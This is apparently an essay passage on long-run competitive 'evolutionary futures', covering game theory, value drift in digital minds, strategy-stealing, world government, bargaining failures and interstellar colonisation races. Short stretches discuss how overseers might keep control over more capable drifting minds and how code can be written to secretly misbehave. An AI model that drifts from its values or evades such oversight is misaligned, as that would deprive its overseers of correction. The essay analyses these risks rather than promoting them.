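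Selection between groups also requires the groups to differ. Once a single convention has spread across the world, such selection cannot replace it until some group departs from it, and fast travel and trade may leave few groups isolated enough to do so.

### When cooperation is not an equilibrium

The herders on the shared pasture are in a different kind of game, a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would be better off if all cooperated but each player always does better by defecting. Each herder gains 9.8 by adding a cow whatever the others do, so the only equilibrium is the one in which they all add a cow.

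Errors cannot establish cooperation here, however long the population waits. Suppose each of ten herders has a 10 per cent chance of forgetting to add a cow each season. All ten will forget in the same season about once in ten billion seasons. The pasture will then recover a little, and the next season every herder who remembers will add a cow. Restraint never becomes the best reply, so the population has no second convention to move to.

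Selection between groups can help only if it is strong. Alexiou and Cooney showed that when competition between groups is weak compared with competition inside them, the whole population ends up defecting. Defectors outbreed cooperators inside a cooperative group, so the group has to win conflicts faster than its cooperation decays. In some games a group does best with a mixture of cooperators and defectors, but their simulations suggest that even extremely strong competition between groups cannot raise average payoffs above those of a group of pure cooperators.

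Punishment can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game. Suppose that each herder who shows restraint can reduce every overgrazer's income by 0.15, say by refusing to trade. With 66 restrained neighbours, an extra cow loses its owner 9.9 in trade, slightly more than the 9.8 it brings in. Restraint is now a convention that holds once about two thirds of the herders follow it, and the results about errors and neighbours apply again. But punishment can also preserve bad conventions. *Group Cooperation without Group Selection* describes a model by Boyd and Richerson in which people who also punish anyone who fails to punish could stabilise any behaviour, cooperative or not. The paper argues that this conclusion is premature and questions whether real people punish in this way. Still, something similar would explain the tyranny in which each official is harsh for fear of the others.

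### Which game is an evolutionary future?

An evolutionary future probably contains both kinds of game. Choosing a common standard for Bostrom's mental modules is a coordination game, and the modules could get stuck with a poor standard. Hanson's colonisation race looks like a prisoner's dilemma, because a colonist who spends everything on new ships gains territory whether or not the others do the same. An arms race could be either. It is a stag hunt if every state would rather live in a disarmed world than be the only one with weapons. But a state that would prefer to be the only one armed has a reason to arm whatever the others do.

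Selection acts on what people gain rather than what they want. Suppose nearly all colonists would happily stop racing for territory if the others stopped. Their preferences make this a stag hunt, in which an agreement could hold. But selection would favour the few who ignored the agreement and kept expanding, because the game is a prisoner's dilemma when payoffs are measured in territory. The long waits in the stag hunt may therefore be too optimistic for an evolutionary future, since they assume that cooperation would sustain itself once it began.

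In another respect these models are too pessimistic, because their agents cannot talk, plan or make agreements. *Coalitional stochastic stability* argues that stochastic stability can give unrealistic results in games where groups of players can act together. In the example with ten agents, seven who agreed to start cooperating on the same day would immediately produce the change that errors produce once in 110,000 periods. They could also repair the convention after an accident, so it would last much longer than 78 periods. With twenty agents the agreement would need fourteen people, which is harder to arrange, but far less than 42,000 times harder. In a prisoner's dilemma the agreement would also have to be enforced, because otherwise everyone who signs it gains by breaking it.

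## Would anyone in such a future still want to leave it?

A coalition can end a poor equilibrium only if enough people want to join. Assadi's first reason for thinking that an evolutionary future might last was that people might come to like living in it. If they do, they might never leave, even if leaving would be easy.

### How competition changes what people want

The clearest cases involve digital minds, because an employer could copy and edit them. Assadi suggests that competition would favour minds that are more focused, more committed to their work, happier doing it, or more afraid of doing it badly. Traits that no longer helped might disappear, as whales' feet did. Hanson has described an economy of this kind at length, and Carl Shulman argues in a 2010 paper on emulated brains that selection could produce copies willing to sacrifice themselves for their group. A copy that doesn't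 mind being deleted at the end of a task costs less to run than one that resists, and it would presumably also see less wrong with a world in which employers delete copies every evening.

The wish to leave could become rare quickly. Suppose half the workers in an economy want to leave it, and the other half multiply 1 per cent faster in each round of copying because discontent doesn't distract them. After about 460 rounds, the discontented make up only 1 per cent of the population. That takes 11,500 years if each round is a human generation of 25 years, but only about nine years if each round is a week.

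Values can also change without selection, because people die and their successors often disagree with them. A foundation that outlives its founders has to hire staff from the general population, whose outlook gradually replaces the founders'. Digital minds could avoid this problem, since they need not age and can staff a new office with copies of themselves.

But Assadi's list includes fear as well as joy. A terrified worker may produce as much as a delighted one, so competition doesn't guarantee contentment. It removes the wish to leave only where that wish hurts production, for instance because unhappy workers strike, quit or daydream. Workers who can do none of these things may go on hating their world indefinitely. Unfortunately, the discontent that competition removes fastest is also the most useful for escape. In the coordination games, people who disliked their situation left a poor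 convention sooner because they experimented more, and a competitive employer would pay to prevent such experiments.

### Does approval show that nothing was lost?

Suppose that a few centuries of competition leave everyone happy with the result. We can judge the result *ex post*, by the values of the people who live in it, or *ex ante*, by the values people held before the competition began. The inhabitants have the advantage of knowing what their life is like. People often dread a change, such as moving to a new country, and are later glad they made it, and in those cases their earlier selves were wrong.

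The trouble is that competition may have determined who the judges are. Bostrom warns against the thought that fitter agents are worthier owners of the world's resources: if a plague killed every mammal, the pathogens would have proved fitter, and nobody would call that a good outcome. Approval of one's circumstances can be one more trait that helps a competitor win. As evidence, it is worth something only if people would be less likely to approve of a bad future than of a good one. Say that the inhabitants would approve of 95 per cent of good futures and 90 per cent of bad ones. Someone who began with even odds that the future was good should then raise the probability only to

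$$\frac{0.95 \times 0.5}{0.95 \times 0.5 + 0.90 \times 0.5} \approx 0.51.$$

The *ex ante* answer, which judges the future by earlier values, also has problems. A devout villager of 1300 might consider a rich secular city ruined, but few of its residents would agree. The earlier values were also shaped by competition. People enjoy music and friendship partly because those tastes helped their ancestors survive, so coming first doesn't give a set of values special authority.

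A better standard is whether a person would have approved of a change in their values before undergoing it, as Bostrom asks. Someone might want to become less jealous, or to learn to enjoy opera, and would lose nothing by succeeding. The same person would probably object if an employer removed their wish for evenings off, however happily they worked afterwards. This standard permits moral growth without treating the approval of a competition's winners as proof that the outcome was good. It doesn't settle every case, because a long series of changes, each approved in advance by the person undergoing it, could still lead to values that the person at the start would have hated.

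The inhabitants' contentment does add some value. A world of conscious workers who enjoy their work contains welfare, whereas Bostrom's mindless outsourcers could report satisfaction without feeling any. But if a future is worth 60 and could have been worth 100, the loss is 40 whether or not its inhabitants notice it.

### Keeping values from changing

All of this assumes that values drift, but advanced technology might prevent that. Bostrom expects error-correcting codes to make copying mistakes negligible, and thinks engineers could encrypt a self-replicating machine's control system so that almost any random change would destroy the machine instead of producing a mutant.

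A mind can make uncorrected errors in its goals much less likely by storing several copies and comparing them. Suppose it keeps three copies and regularly corrects any digit in which one differs from the other two. If each copy has an independent one-in-a-million chance of getting a given digit wrong between checks, the chance that at least two get it wrong is about three in a trillion. With five copies, the chance that at least three get it wrong is about one in a hundred quadrillion. The calculation fails if something damages all the copies at once, which is a reason to keep them far apart.

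Stored information also needs someone to act on it. Assadi points to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost all human work better or more cheaply than people can. Such systems could maintain their own records, respond intelligently to physical threats, and apply the stored values to decisions without aging. If a system's values drifted, its operators might reset it to an earlier version. *AGI and Lock-in*, by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, argues that institutions built on such systems could pursue detailed values for millions of years and plausibly much longer.

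It is easier to preserve a mind's data exactly than to preserve its values as it develops. Present AI systems don't store their goals in a separate component that an engineer could freeze while upgrading the rest. Even if a mind had such a component, its understanding of the words stored there could change while the words stayed the same. Bostrom similarly argues that, even with perfect copying, new combinations of mental modules, new abilities and new ideas could change an upload's character in ways nobody predicted. Preventing this might require a society with no experimentation, which he considers undesirable in itself.

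His more flexible proposal is the safety pact. Before modifying yourself, you give trusted agents the power to reverse the modification if they believe it has changed you in a way you would not have approved of. An upload can appoint an unmodified copy of itself to watch the process and undo it within an agreed period if it has gone badly.

A pact of this kind protects against sudden changes better than gradual ones. An overseer that compares each version only with the one before might allow seventy changes of 1 per cent each, after which less than half of the original would remain. Comparing each version with the original would catch this drift, but the original may no longer understand the versions it is judging. The overseer also needs to keep its power over a mind that may have become far more capable. Because pacts take time, a competitor who upgrades without waiting for approval gets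 ahead in a race.

Competition probably favours different amounts of care in different circumstances. Actors who never check their successors soon have descendants who share little with them, while actors who check everything expand slowly, so those who check a moderate amount may spread furthest. Haste should be more of an advantage near a new frontier, where resources are plentiful and the best designs are untested, than after all the territory has owners. Values might therefore drift most during an expansion and then stabilise in whatever form the expansion happened to favour.

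The main problem with treating preservation as a safeguard is that error correction would protect a love of drudgery just as well as a love of music. Bostrom assumes that some people alive today would gladly upload, make many copies of themselves and give up leisure if it helped them multiply. Even perfect copying wouldn't stop their descendants from taking over. The technology preserves a way out only if the people who use it first have values worth keeping and can then compete successfully with everyone else.

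### Competing first and enjoying it later

Actors with good values may be able to keep up with their competitors. According to the strategy-stealing assumption, they can copy any competitor's strategy and so have no built-in disadvantage. For example, two neighbouring civilisations might start to colonise space at the same time, one wanting to fill the universe with happy lives and the other wanting only to expand. The first can behave exactly like the second until it gets to the most distant galaxies it can reach, and then start creating happy lives.

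Its only handicap is the weight of some extra instructions. A self-replicating probe has to carry star charts and an enormous technical library anyway, so a note on what to do at the end might add a billionth to its memory and slow it by perhaps a trillionth. If $\varepsilon$ is the fraction by which the probe is slower and $D$ is the distance its rival has travelled, it falls behind by $\varepsilon D$. After ten billion light-years this is

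$$10^{-12} \times 10^{10} = 0.01 \text{ light-years},$$

or about four days' travel at nearly the speed of light. Collisions with dust and the uneven spacing of stars would make more difference. Over a trillion trillion light-years, the same handicap would let the faster probes get a trillion light-years ahead and surround the slower ones. But the expansion of the universe puts everything beyond some billions of light-years out of reach, so the race ends long before then.

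The race eventually ends, which also limits the waste. Burning a star system for extra speed makes sense to the patient civilisation while many systems remain unclaimed. As those run out, it can stop, and the last systems it settles stay intact because there is nowhere further to send ships. This requires enormous self-control, which is presumably easier to design into probes than to expect of people.

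A more general version of the argument is that selection need not favour selfishness. Animals don't reason backwards from distant goals, so the ones that left descendants were those with direct desires for food and sex. Similarly, the companies that valued growth for its own sake often grew the most. But minds that plan far ahead can gather resources for any purpose, so selection would favour some purposes over others much less strongly.

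Competition would still favour patience. Suppose two investors start with equal fortunes and both earn 5 per cent a year. One reinvests everything, while the other spends a little, so the second fortune grows by only 4 per cent a year. After 500 years, the first fortune would be about 120 times as large as the second. People who care mainly about their own near future would lose influence to people who care about the distant future, as many altruists do. Even a small minority of altruists might matter a great deal, since they would spend their share on making the world good, while others would improve it only by accident.

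The argument that competition favors patience is stronger than the argument that it favors altruism. A patient fanatic gains as much from reinvesting as a patient philanthropist does, so the outcome depends on what far-sighted people happen to want. Those who want the right things may also fail to pay for them. Bostrom imagines a million people who all hope that beings capable of play and love will exist in the distant future. Each knows that one contribution makes almost no difference and spends the money on something else, so the beings disappear even though nobody's values changed.

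Brian Tomasik is even more pessimistic. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* (2011), he considers it far from clear that human values will shape space colonisation. Even if they do, he thinks colonisation is more likely to increase total suffering than to reduce it. If the probes' control systems can suffer, competing colonisers who imitate a ruthless rival for billions of years might cause a lot of misery before the happy lives begin. But a probe is mostly fuel, engines and shielding, so it might carry few minds compared with the number the same resources could support later.

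### Strategies that good values can't copy

The strategy-stealing assumption concerns values rather than labour. Biological humans will almost certainly stop being the cheapest workers once AGI exists. But machines could do all the work in service of human values, just as a security guard can protect children whom only the parents love. The assumption also sets aside the difficulty of getting a machine to pursue any intended goal. Even if engineers solve that problem, some goals may put the machines that pursue them at a competitive disadvantage.

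Many destructive competitions involve no such disadvantage. Like the herders on the shared pasture, colonists who burn whole star systems for speed may all wish that everyone would stop. They would then have a reason to agree to stop, and better technology may make such agreements easier to keep.

An agent that only wants to expand and consume resources as fast as possible, sometimes called a locust, has no later use for those resources, so it gains nothing from an agreement to conserve them. An agent that wants to make paperclips will also race for territory, but it needs the matter later, so it will join an agreement not to burn galaxies just to travel 1 per cent faster. Anyone who holds back in the hope that a locust will do the same gives it more space.

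Good values could also be a handicap in more ordinary ways. An honest actor can't lie even when lying would help. If the most effective strategy involves tyranny or mass suffering, someone who copies it loses part of what they were fighting for. Anyone who has to keep frail biological humans alive gives an enemy something to threaten. Some values may be easier to spread by persuasion than others, and an actor who never asks whether a plan is wrong can launch its probes while others are still deliberating. Liberal societies have competed well for a century or two, but they are a small sample of the possible ways to run a society.

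Testing the assumption against the most dangerous opponent imaginable is a little unfair. No set of values could be a match for every other, because competitiveness has no single ranking. A shark, for example, beats a gorilla in the water and loses on land. Competition might never produce a full locust, but it could gradually approach one, because people who first want money or growth for some purpose can come to want it for its own sake, and may get better at acquiring it as a result.

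How much locusts would cost depends largely on whether settled space is easy to defend. Let $d$ be the probability that it is, and let $s$ be the share of territory that locusts claim before anyone else arrives. If defence is easy, they keep that share. If it isn't, suppose they eventually take everything. With value proportional to resources, and locust territory worth nothing, the expected fraction of value lost is

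$$L = (1 - d) + d s.$$

| Chance that defence is easy | Locusts' initial share | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | almost 0 | 20% |
| 80% | 10% | 28% |
| 80% | 50% | 60% |
| 50% | almost 0 | 50% |
| 50% | 50% | 75% |

Someone who is 80 per cent confident in defence can therefore put the expected loss near 20 per cent, which is serious but far from total. This estimate assumes that locusts are rare when the expansion begins, since defence would also protect them if they made up half the colonists.

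As with the enclaves, the main reason to expect defence to be easy is the distance between stars. But the most productive structures in space may be huge and unable to dodge attacks, and an attacker might find a way to make stars explode. Vacuum decay would be worse. In this hypothetical process, a bubble of altered space spreads at nearly the speed of light and destroys everything it meets. If a small group could trigger it, no local defence would help. These dangers are a reason to stop locusts before they spread, but doing so would take a degree of central control that is itself frightening.

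### Could competition produce good values by itself?

A locust world might be less bleak than the name suggests. Its inhabitants would have to build starships and outthink their rivals, so they would be highly intelligent and keep learning. If any mind that models itself and its surroundings is conscious, they would be conscious too. Pleasure, beauty and concern for the weak seem less likely to survive.

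The world need not be monotonous either. Plankton compete fiercely in water that is much the same everywhere, yet no single type has replaced all the rest. Once one type becomes common, others gain by specialising against it, and its advantage shrinks. Biologists call this frequency-dependent selection.

Competition between groups also helped create the values that people now fear losing, such as affection, anger at cheats and a sense of fairness, because these values keep cooperation going. Digital minds might develop similar values if they have roughly equal power, gain from trade, communicate well and remember how others behaved.

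A repeated prisoner's dilemma shows why these conditions matter. Suppose two agents each earn 3 when both cooperate and 1 when both cheat, while an agent who cheats a cooperator earns 5. Anyone whom a partner has cheated never cooperates with that partner again. If $\delta$ is the chance, after each meeting, that the two will meet again, cooperating is at least as profitable as cheating when

$$\frac{3}{1-\delta} \ge 5 + \frac{\delta}{1-\delta},$$

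which simplifies to $\delta \ge \tfrac{1}{2}$. Agents with no kindness at all will therefore cooperate if they are at least as likely as not to meet again. But if one of them is too weak to withhold anything, the other can earn 5 at every meeting and has no reason to stop.

Digital minds would meet some of these conditions better than people do. They could have perfect memories and might inspect each other's thoughts, which would make cheating difficult. They might also merge. For example, a mind that wants paperclips and holds 99 per cent of the bargaining power could absorb one that wants staples by giving staples a 1 per cent weight in the combined mind's goals. Humane values might survive in the same way, as a small part of a much larger mind's goals, provided no part of that mind starts multiplying for its own benefit.

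However, useful cooperation isn't friendship. An ally who is friendly only because it is useful will turn against you when it stops being useful. Humans follow rules such as "don't steal" partly because they can't work out the best moment to break them, and a mind that could calculate this every time might cooperate constantly without anything like a conscience. It could also explore without curiosity and practise without play. A world containing only companies could still have reputations and contracts, but it would be lifeless.

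The cooperation might also leave people out, since competition seems to produce cooperation fairly reliably but not kindness. Humans are often kind to those who can return a favour or take revenge, but their treatment of other animals shows how little this helps anyone who can't. Even under similar pressures, digital minds wouldn't necessarily develop human instincts, because evolution can solve the same problem in different ways, as it did with the legs of crabs and mice.

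All these arguments treat the development of AI as a kind of natural selection. The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich argue in *The Selfish Machine?* that this may be a poor model. They compare AI to domesticated animals, which breeders select for traits such as docility. Developers, like breeders, use foresight to decide which systems to copy, so they argue that even intense market competition need not favour selfish machines. The exception is AI that "goes feral" and reproduces without human supervision.

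The comparison is a good reason not to assume that machines will acquire a drive to survive and dominate. It is less reassuring about an evolutionary future as a whole, because the breeders are competing too. A firm may prefer obedient systems but still have to sell whatever wins customers from its rivals. Docile machines would carry out an arms race as obediently as any other task their owners gave them. However, the owners would keep their own wish for something better for longer than if machines had taken over the decisions.

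### Could lost values come back?

Even if good values died out, later minds might rediscover them. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* compares reaching a mostly great future to achieving flight. Very few arrangements of metal can fly, yet aircraft are common because people set out to design them. Wings also evolved more than once. People might similarly seek out and reach a great future, even if very few possible futures would be great.

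Assadi distinguishes realist from subjectivist moral convergence. On the realist view, there are moral facts, and careful thinkers who started with different views would discover the same ones. On the subjectivist view, there are no such facts, but people's values would still converge if they reflected for long enough.

Value drift is a much bigger problem for the subjectivist version. People who begin with similar feelings may plausibly converge through reflection, but competition may have replaced those feelings. Workers who love drudgery might reflect for a thousand years and end up loving it more consistently. If there are moral facts, they would still be there to find. But finding them takes time that a competitor could spend on something else, and a mind could know that its world was bad without caring.

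The comparison with flight is weaker here for the same reason. Wings evolved because flying helped animals survive, and engineers built aircraft because they wanted to fly. In an evolutionary future, selection favors whatever competes best, and there may be nobody left who wants to build anything better. Rediscovery seems most likely where competitive pressure is low, such as in a well-defended enclave or once no unclaimed territory remains.

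The wish to leave would also have to reach the people whose choices could change the outcome. If all the herders who have lost their cattle come to agree that the land should recover, but the owners of the largest herds do not, the pasture will stay overgrazed.

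## Would they be able to leave it?

If some powerful people still want a different future, Assadi's three conditions for preventing an evolutionary future (a world government, strong coordination among many powers, and a strong defensive advantage) could also help them end one that had already begun. Ending it would be harder than preventing it, because a government that exists before the first colony ships leave can refuse to let them go, while one that forms ten thousand years later has to deal with whoever is already out there. Assadi claims only that nobody can choose the future if all three conditions are missing, so a world government might still choose badly or do nothing.

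### A world government

The sociologist Max Weber defined a state as a community that successfully claims a monopoly on legitimate violence within a territory. Assadi drops the territorial limit because a world government would have to cover every place where humans or their successors live. Such a government could use its monopoly on force to ban practices that win competitions but lead to a future nobody wants. In space, it could assign property and confiscate it from anyone who broke the rules, so that colonists gained less by sacrificing everything for speed.

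Bostrom wants such a government to change which kinds of mind do well. It could ban the outsourcing of mental faculties, but a ban would often rule out the most efficient way to work. The government would do better to tax outsourcing and subsidise minds that keep their capacity for play and experience. People would then outsource only where the gains were largest. Minds with no interest in play could carry on working, as long as they didn't crowd out the others.

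A single country could pass the same laws, but they would reduce its output and not its rivals'. Suppose two countries start with equal economies. One grows by 3 per cent a year, and the other, which subsidises play, by 2.5 per cent. After 500 years, the first economy is about 11 times as large as the second. Selection now acts on countries instead of individuals, and the playful country eventually falls to its rival, becomes irrelevant or repeals its laws. If its leaders see this coming, they may repeal the laws at once. Bostrom concludes that only a singleton, which has no rivals, could control evolution. Hanson (2003) had gone further, writing to a futurist mailing list that nothing short of "unified control over the universe" would do in the long run.

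This conclusion is less restrictive than it sounds. Bostrom counts a stable alliance of leading powers as a singleton, so much of what Assadi calls strong coordination would qualify. The exception is a strong defensive advantage. If a rich country can't conquer a poor one, the playful country may keep its laws even if it ends up with a tiny share of the world's wealth.

A world government could form by consent. The American states joined in a weak confederation and replaced it with a stronger federal government within a decade. Today's international bodies mostly rely on incentives milder than force. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for example, helps countries with civilian nuclear power and withholds that help from those it believes are seeking weapons. Hanson has suggested that national elites are merging into a world elite that might gradually become a government. Assadi is less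 convinced, and points out in the Hear This Idea interview that many of Europe's rulers before the First World War were related through Queen Victoria. A new ideology might also create a world government where existing institutions can't. Someone in 600 AD wondering whether one state would ever control the Middle East and North Africa would have studied the Persian and Byzantine empires and missed the rise of Islam.

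The other way is conquest, which uneven growth could make possible. Industrialization took Britain from about 1 per cent of the world's output to about 15 per cent, and it acquired the largest empire in history. The United States and China each produce roughly 15 per cent now. To reach 95 per cent, either would have to grow about 108-fold relative to everyone else. That would take 71 years if it grew by 10 per cent a year and the rest of the world by 3 per cent, or 20 years if it grew by 30 per cent. But several countries might speed up together, and wealth alone may not be enough for conquest. North Korea has about a twentieth of South Korea's output, yet its artillery and nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to attack.

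A world government might become easier to create and run over time as surveillance and lie detection improve, and Bostrom thinks a series of disasters might persuade people that they need one. Conquest through faster growth would become harder after technological maturity, because it requires one power to pull ahead and there would be little left to invent that would let it do so. If several powers reached maturity together, the world could stay divided for a very long time.

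### Bostrom's detour

In a war, minds that could scan each other's motives might bind themselves permanently to a coalition, and each coalition would compete for allies while the outcome was uncertain. These permanent alliances could protect eudaemonic agents, but they would also produce a singleton, even if nobody fought the war for that purpose.

Bostrom calls this a detour because people could have created the same regime without the war. The war would waste resources, kill many of the participants and rule out years of useful cooperation. He also has to assume that nobody uses a weapon that kills everyone.

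Eudaemonic agents do better if the detour comes early. If two coalitions hold 46 and 44 per cent of the world's military strength, a eudaemonic group with the other 10 per cent can decide a war between them and demand large concessions in return. After a few more centuries of competition, the same group might have only 1 per cent. It could then decide the war only if the two sides were almost equal, so neither would have much reason to promise it anything.

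Minds that can permanently bind themselves to an agreement should be able to do so before a war starts. If they go to war anyway, something must have prevented them from agreeing.

### Why rivals fail to agree

For this problem, Assadi draws on *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) by the political scientist James Fearon. War destroys lives and property, so both sides would do better to predict the result and divide the prize accordingly. Suppose two states dispute territory worth 100, state A has a 60 per cent chance of winning a war over it, and each side would lose lives and property worth 10 in the fighting. A can expect 50 from war and B can expect 30, so both would prefer any settlement that gave A between 50 and 70 to war.

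One obstacle is private information. If A thinks its chance of winning is 85 per cent, it will demand at least 75. But if B still puts A's chance at 60 per cent, it will concede no more than 70. In general, no settlement satisfies both sides if

$$p_A - p_B > \frac{c_A + c_B}{V},$$

where $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the two sides' estimates of A's chance of winning, $c_A$ and $c_B$ are the costs of war to each, and $V$ is the value of the prize. The states could compare their evidence, but military evidence is dangerous to share. Russian microphones in the Pentagon would help Moscow to trust Washington, but they would also make the United States much weaker.

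The other obstacle is commitment. Suppose both states agree that A's chance of winning is 60 per cent, and A accepts 60 per cent of the territory. The extra land makes A stronger, and its chance of winning a new war rises to 80 per cent. A can now demand between 70 and 90 per cent of the territory, which leaves B with 30 per cent at most. B could expect that much from fighting at the start, so it has no reason to accept the original settlement unless A can bind itself not to ask for more. A firm could make that promise in a contract enforced by the courts, but no court can force sovereign states to comply.

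Both obstacles apply to other kinds of competition. Two colonising powers might each want to slow down, but neither can see how many ships the other is building, and either one becomes weaker if it keeps an agreement that the other breaks.

### Technologies for keeping promises

New technology might solve the information problem by revealing only what the other side needs to know. A bomb-sniffing dog can already tell a guard whether a bag contains explosives without showing what else is inside. A zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of showing that a statement is true without revealing why, might similarly let a state prove that it could retaliate after a nuclear attack without giving away where its missiles are. Reliable lie detectors would also help, as would inspectors as widely trusted as the Red Cross.

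States could address the commitment problem by putting money in escrow, which they would lose if they broke the agreement. Jon Hovi and colleagues have proposed this for climate treaties. If cheating gains a state 20 and inspectors catch half of all cheats, the deposit must be more than 40 to deter cheating. After the Iranian revolution, a joint commission settled claims between Iran and the United States out of frozen Iranian assets, apparently with considerable success. But it is hard to see what anyone could deposit that would be worth more than a galaxy, or who would hold it.

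Rivals might instead build machines that enforce a treaty whether or not its makers still want them to, but they would then have to trust the machines. In the Underhanded C Contest, programmers write code that looks innocent to expert readers but secretly misbehaves. The 2015 task was to write a program that checks whether a dismantled object was really a nuclear weapon. The winning entry could confirm an object with only a tiny amount of fissile material as a weapon, so a state that used it could have kept weapons it claimed to have destroyed. Programming languages that allow mathematical proofs about code would make such tricks harder, but the two sides could still misunderstand what they had proved.

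Some writers expect advanced AI systems to cooperate almost perfectly by reading each other's code and rewriting their own to lock in promises. Assadi doubts the evidence supports this much confidence. If future systems resemble today's neural networks, their code may be no easier for them to read than human brains are for us. Technology may also improve deception as much as transparency.

### What fishers in Turkey managed

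The economist Elinor Ostrom showed that people can solve collective action problems without a government or elaborate technology. In the 1970s, the fishers of Alanya, on the Turkish coast, limited the number of licences and divided the water into numbered spots, far enough apart that boats did not interfere with one another. Each licensed fisher drew a starting spot by lot and moved to the next spot each day, so everyone got a turn at the good places. The fishers enforced the rules themselves, since anyone who found another boat in their spot stood to lose the day's catch.

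Farmers in Switzerland and Japan have shared land under similar arrangements for centuries. States also agreed to restrict the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, though no world government could compel them. These cases are good evidence that Garrett Hardin, who popularised the phrase "the tragedy of the commons", was wrong to think that only a state could prevent such a tragedy.

The Alanya fishery is weaker evidence about an evolutionary future. The fishers could see a violation on the day it happened, and they went on living beside the person responsible. Colonists in different star systems might learn of a violation thousands of years later and have no way to respond. Colonists who broke an agreement might also outgrow those who kept it, whereas a fisher who cheated for one season didn't return the next year with a much larger fleet.

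Whether agreement gets harder with time depends partly on wealth. An extra thousand dollars means much less to a billionaire than to someone with a thousand dollars, so rich people have less reason to risk their lives in a fight. This is one reason Assadi hopes coordination will improve. But a return to subsistence would reverse the effect, since people who can barely support themselves have little to lose. If uncontrolled competition eventually pushes incomes down that far, people would do better to negotiate while they are still comfortable.

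### Burning the cosmic commons

Waiting is most dangerous in space. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson (1998) modelled colonists who travel between "oases", such as stars, across nearly empty space. A ship, or "seed", lands at an oasis and founds a colony. The colony grows for a while and then launches its own seeds, most of which never arrive. Whoever reaches an oasis first keeps it. Hanson assumes that colonists' values vary or can change, that each colony makes its own decisions, and that the process continues long enough for selection to determine who is at the front.

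The colonists at the front are those whose lineage advances fastest without dying out. In a slightly simplified notation, they maximise the speed

$$\frac{x}{T}, \quad \text{subject to} \quad G = \frac{R}{C A} \ge 1.$$

Here $x$ is the distance of each flight and $T$ is the time from one landing to the next. $R$ is the amount of resources the colony can use for seeds when it launches them, $C$ is the amount needed to make one seed, and $A$ is the number of seeds it must launch for one to survive. $G$ is therefore the average number of surviving seeds per colony. At the front, $G$ is 1. If it were higher, some colonists could launch a little earlier, still leave enough descendants, and pull ahead of the rest.

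To see how strict this is, suppose a new colony has the resources for one seed and doubles its resources every century. Each flight covers 50 light-years and takes 100 years, and one seed in a thousand survives. After ten centuries the colony can launch 1,024 seeds, about one of which will survive, so its lineage moves 50 light-years every 1,100 years. Another colony spends half its resources on art and music. It needs an extra century to build the same number of seeds, so its lineage moves 50 light-years every 1,200 years. After a million years the second lineage is almost 3,800 light-years behind, and its rivals have had first choice of every star on the way. Nobody has attacked it or forbidden its music, and its only disadvantage is arriving later.

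In Hanson's model, the colonization front leaves some resources behind, despite what the paper's title suggests. Hanson compares the front to a wildfire that consumes the kindling and leaves most of the slow-burning trunks. Colonists in a hurry take whatever supports rapid growth and ignore resources that yield slowly, which might include most of a star's light and mass. Those who fall behind still want to catch up, so few stay. Hanson suggests that such a wave might have passed our region long ago without leaving obvious traces, which would explain why astronomers see so many apparently unused stars.

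People who wanted something better might therefore live well on what the race left behind, but they would have to get there before a slower wave of colonists who were content with poorer resources. Hanson notes that a second wave from the same origin, at 79 per cent of the first one's speed, would reach only about half the volume, but he doesn't model such waves in detail. In a 1998 email exchange, the computer scientist Wei Dai suggested that the pressure for speed might apply only at the borders between regions. Hanson doubted that the interiors would escape it for long.

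A more basic objection is that the race may involve too few generations of colonies for selection to have much effect. At 50 light-years per flight, crossing a galaxy 100,000 light-years wide takes 2,000 generations. But *Relativistic Colonization* reports an argument by Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg that one solar system has enough material and energy to send a probe directly to every reachable galaxy. Each probe could then copy itself and send the copies to every star there. *Space races* notes that these long flights mean few generations, and so fewer opportunities for values to change than in Hanson's model. It adds that this plan is not optimised for speed, so competitors might choose a different one.

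If the objection is right, the outcome depends much more on the values of whoever launches the first probes and much less on later selection. Value drift would then be less likely, but a bad start would be no easier to correct. In a later essay on the same kind of frontier, published in 2008, Hanson wrote that the outcome depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate "during a crucial era".

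### Orders that arrive too late

After the ships have left, a new government can't easily call them back. A ship travelling at a fraction $v$ of the speed of light, with a head start of $h$ years, receives a radio message after

$$\frac{h v}{1 - v} \text{ years.}$$

| Speed of the ship | Delay for a message sent 1,000 years after launch |
|---|---|
| 50% of light speed | 1,000 years |
| 90% | 9,000 years |
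| 99% | 99,000 years |
| 99.9% | 999,000 years |

Even if the ship stops as soon as it receives the message, its reply takes as long to return as the message took to arrive. The crew may also ignore the message.

Bostrom proposes that, before departure, a singleton could give every colonist a basic desire to obey its laws, including a law that their descendants must have the same desire. It could delay colonisation until it knew how to do this and require stricter checks as technology improved, so that the chance of defection approached zero.

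But a growing civilisation has to improve its checks against defection faster than it multiplies. Suppose the first generation has 1,000 probes, each with a one in a million chance of producing a defector, and that in each later generation the number of probes doubles while the chance per probe halves. The chance of at least one defector then stays at about one in a thousand per generation, and over 1,000 generations the cumulative chance reaches about 63 per cent. A single defector might not matter if its neighbours could contain it, which depends on who would win a war in space.

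### Does defence win in space?

If defenders can beat attackers easily enough, people could leave the competition without anyone's permission. Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours argues that defenders would have the advantage, relying on an analysis by the AI researcher Beren Millidge. They imagine a war between two neighbouring galaxies, each with a single technologically mature civilisation that uses the energy of all its stars.

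The attacker has three possible weapons. Lasers that combined the output of a whole galaxy could destroy a planet in about a millisecond and would give no warning. But neighbouring galaxies are about 2.5 million light-years apart, so the attacker sees a target where it was 2.5 million years ago, and the beam takes another 2.5 million years to arrive. The beam can hit a star or a planet, whose movements are predictable, but probably not a habitat that keeps changing course.

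Projectiles can steer, but they are slower than light. At 90 per cent of light speed, they would arrive more than 250,000 years after the light from their launch. The defender would only have to push them slightly off course, which would take far less energy than launching them. An invasion fleet would have to brake at its destination, which would make it visible for thousands of years. It would then face an entire galaxy's industry alone.

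A defender that has dispersed its population among billions of moving habitats can survive almost anything, and an attacker would use up more resources than it could hope to gain. Wiblin expects each galaxy to remain with whoever settled it first.

Branwen (2009) reaches the opposite conclusion in *Colder Wars*. Attacks can come from any direction, fortifications are useless, and a victim may not know whom to punish. Deterrence would then fail, and Branwen considers pre-emptive strikes almost guaranteed.

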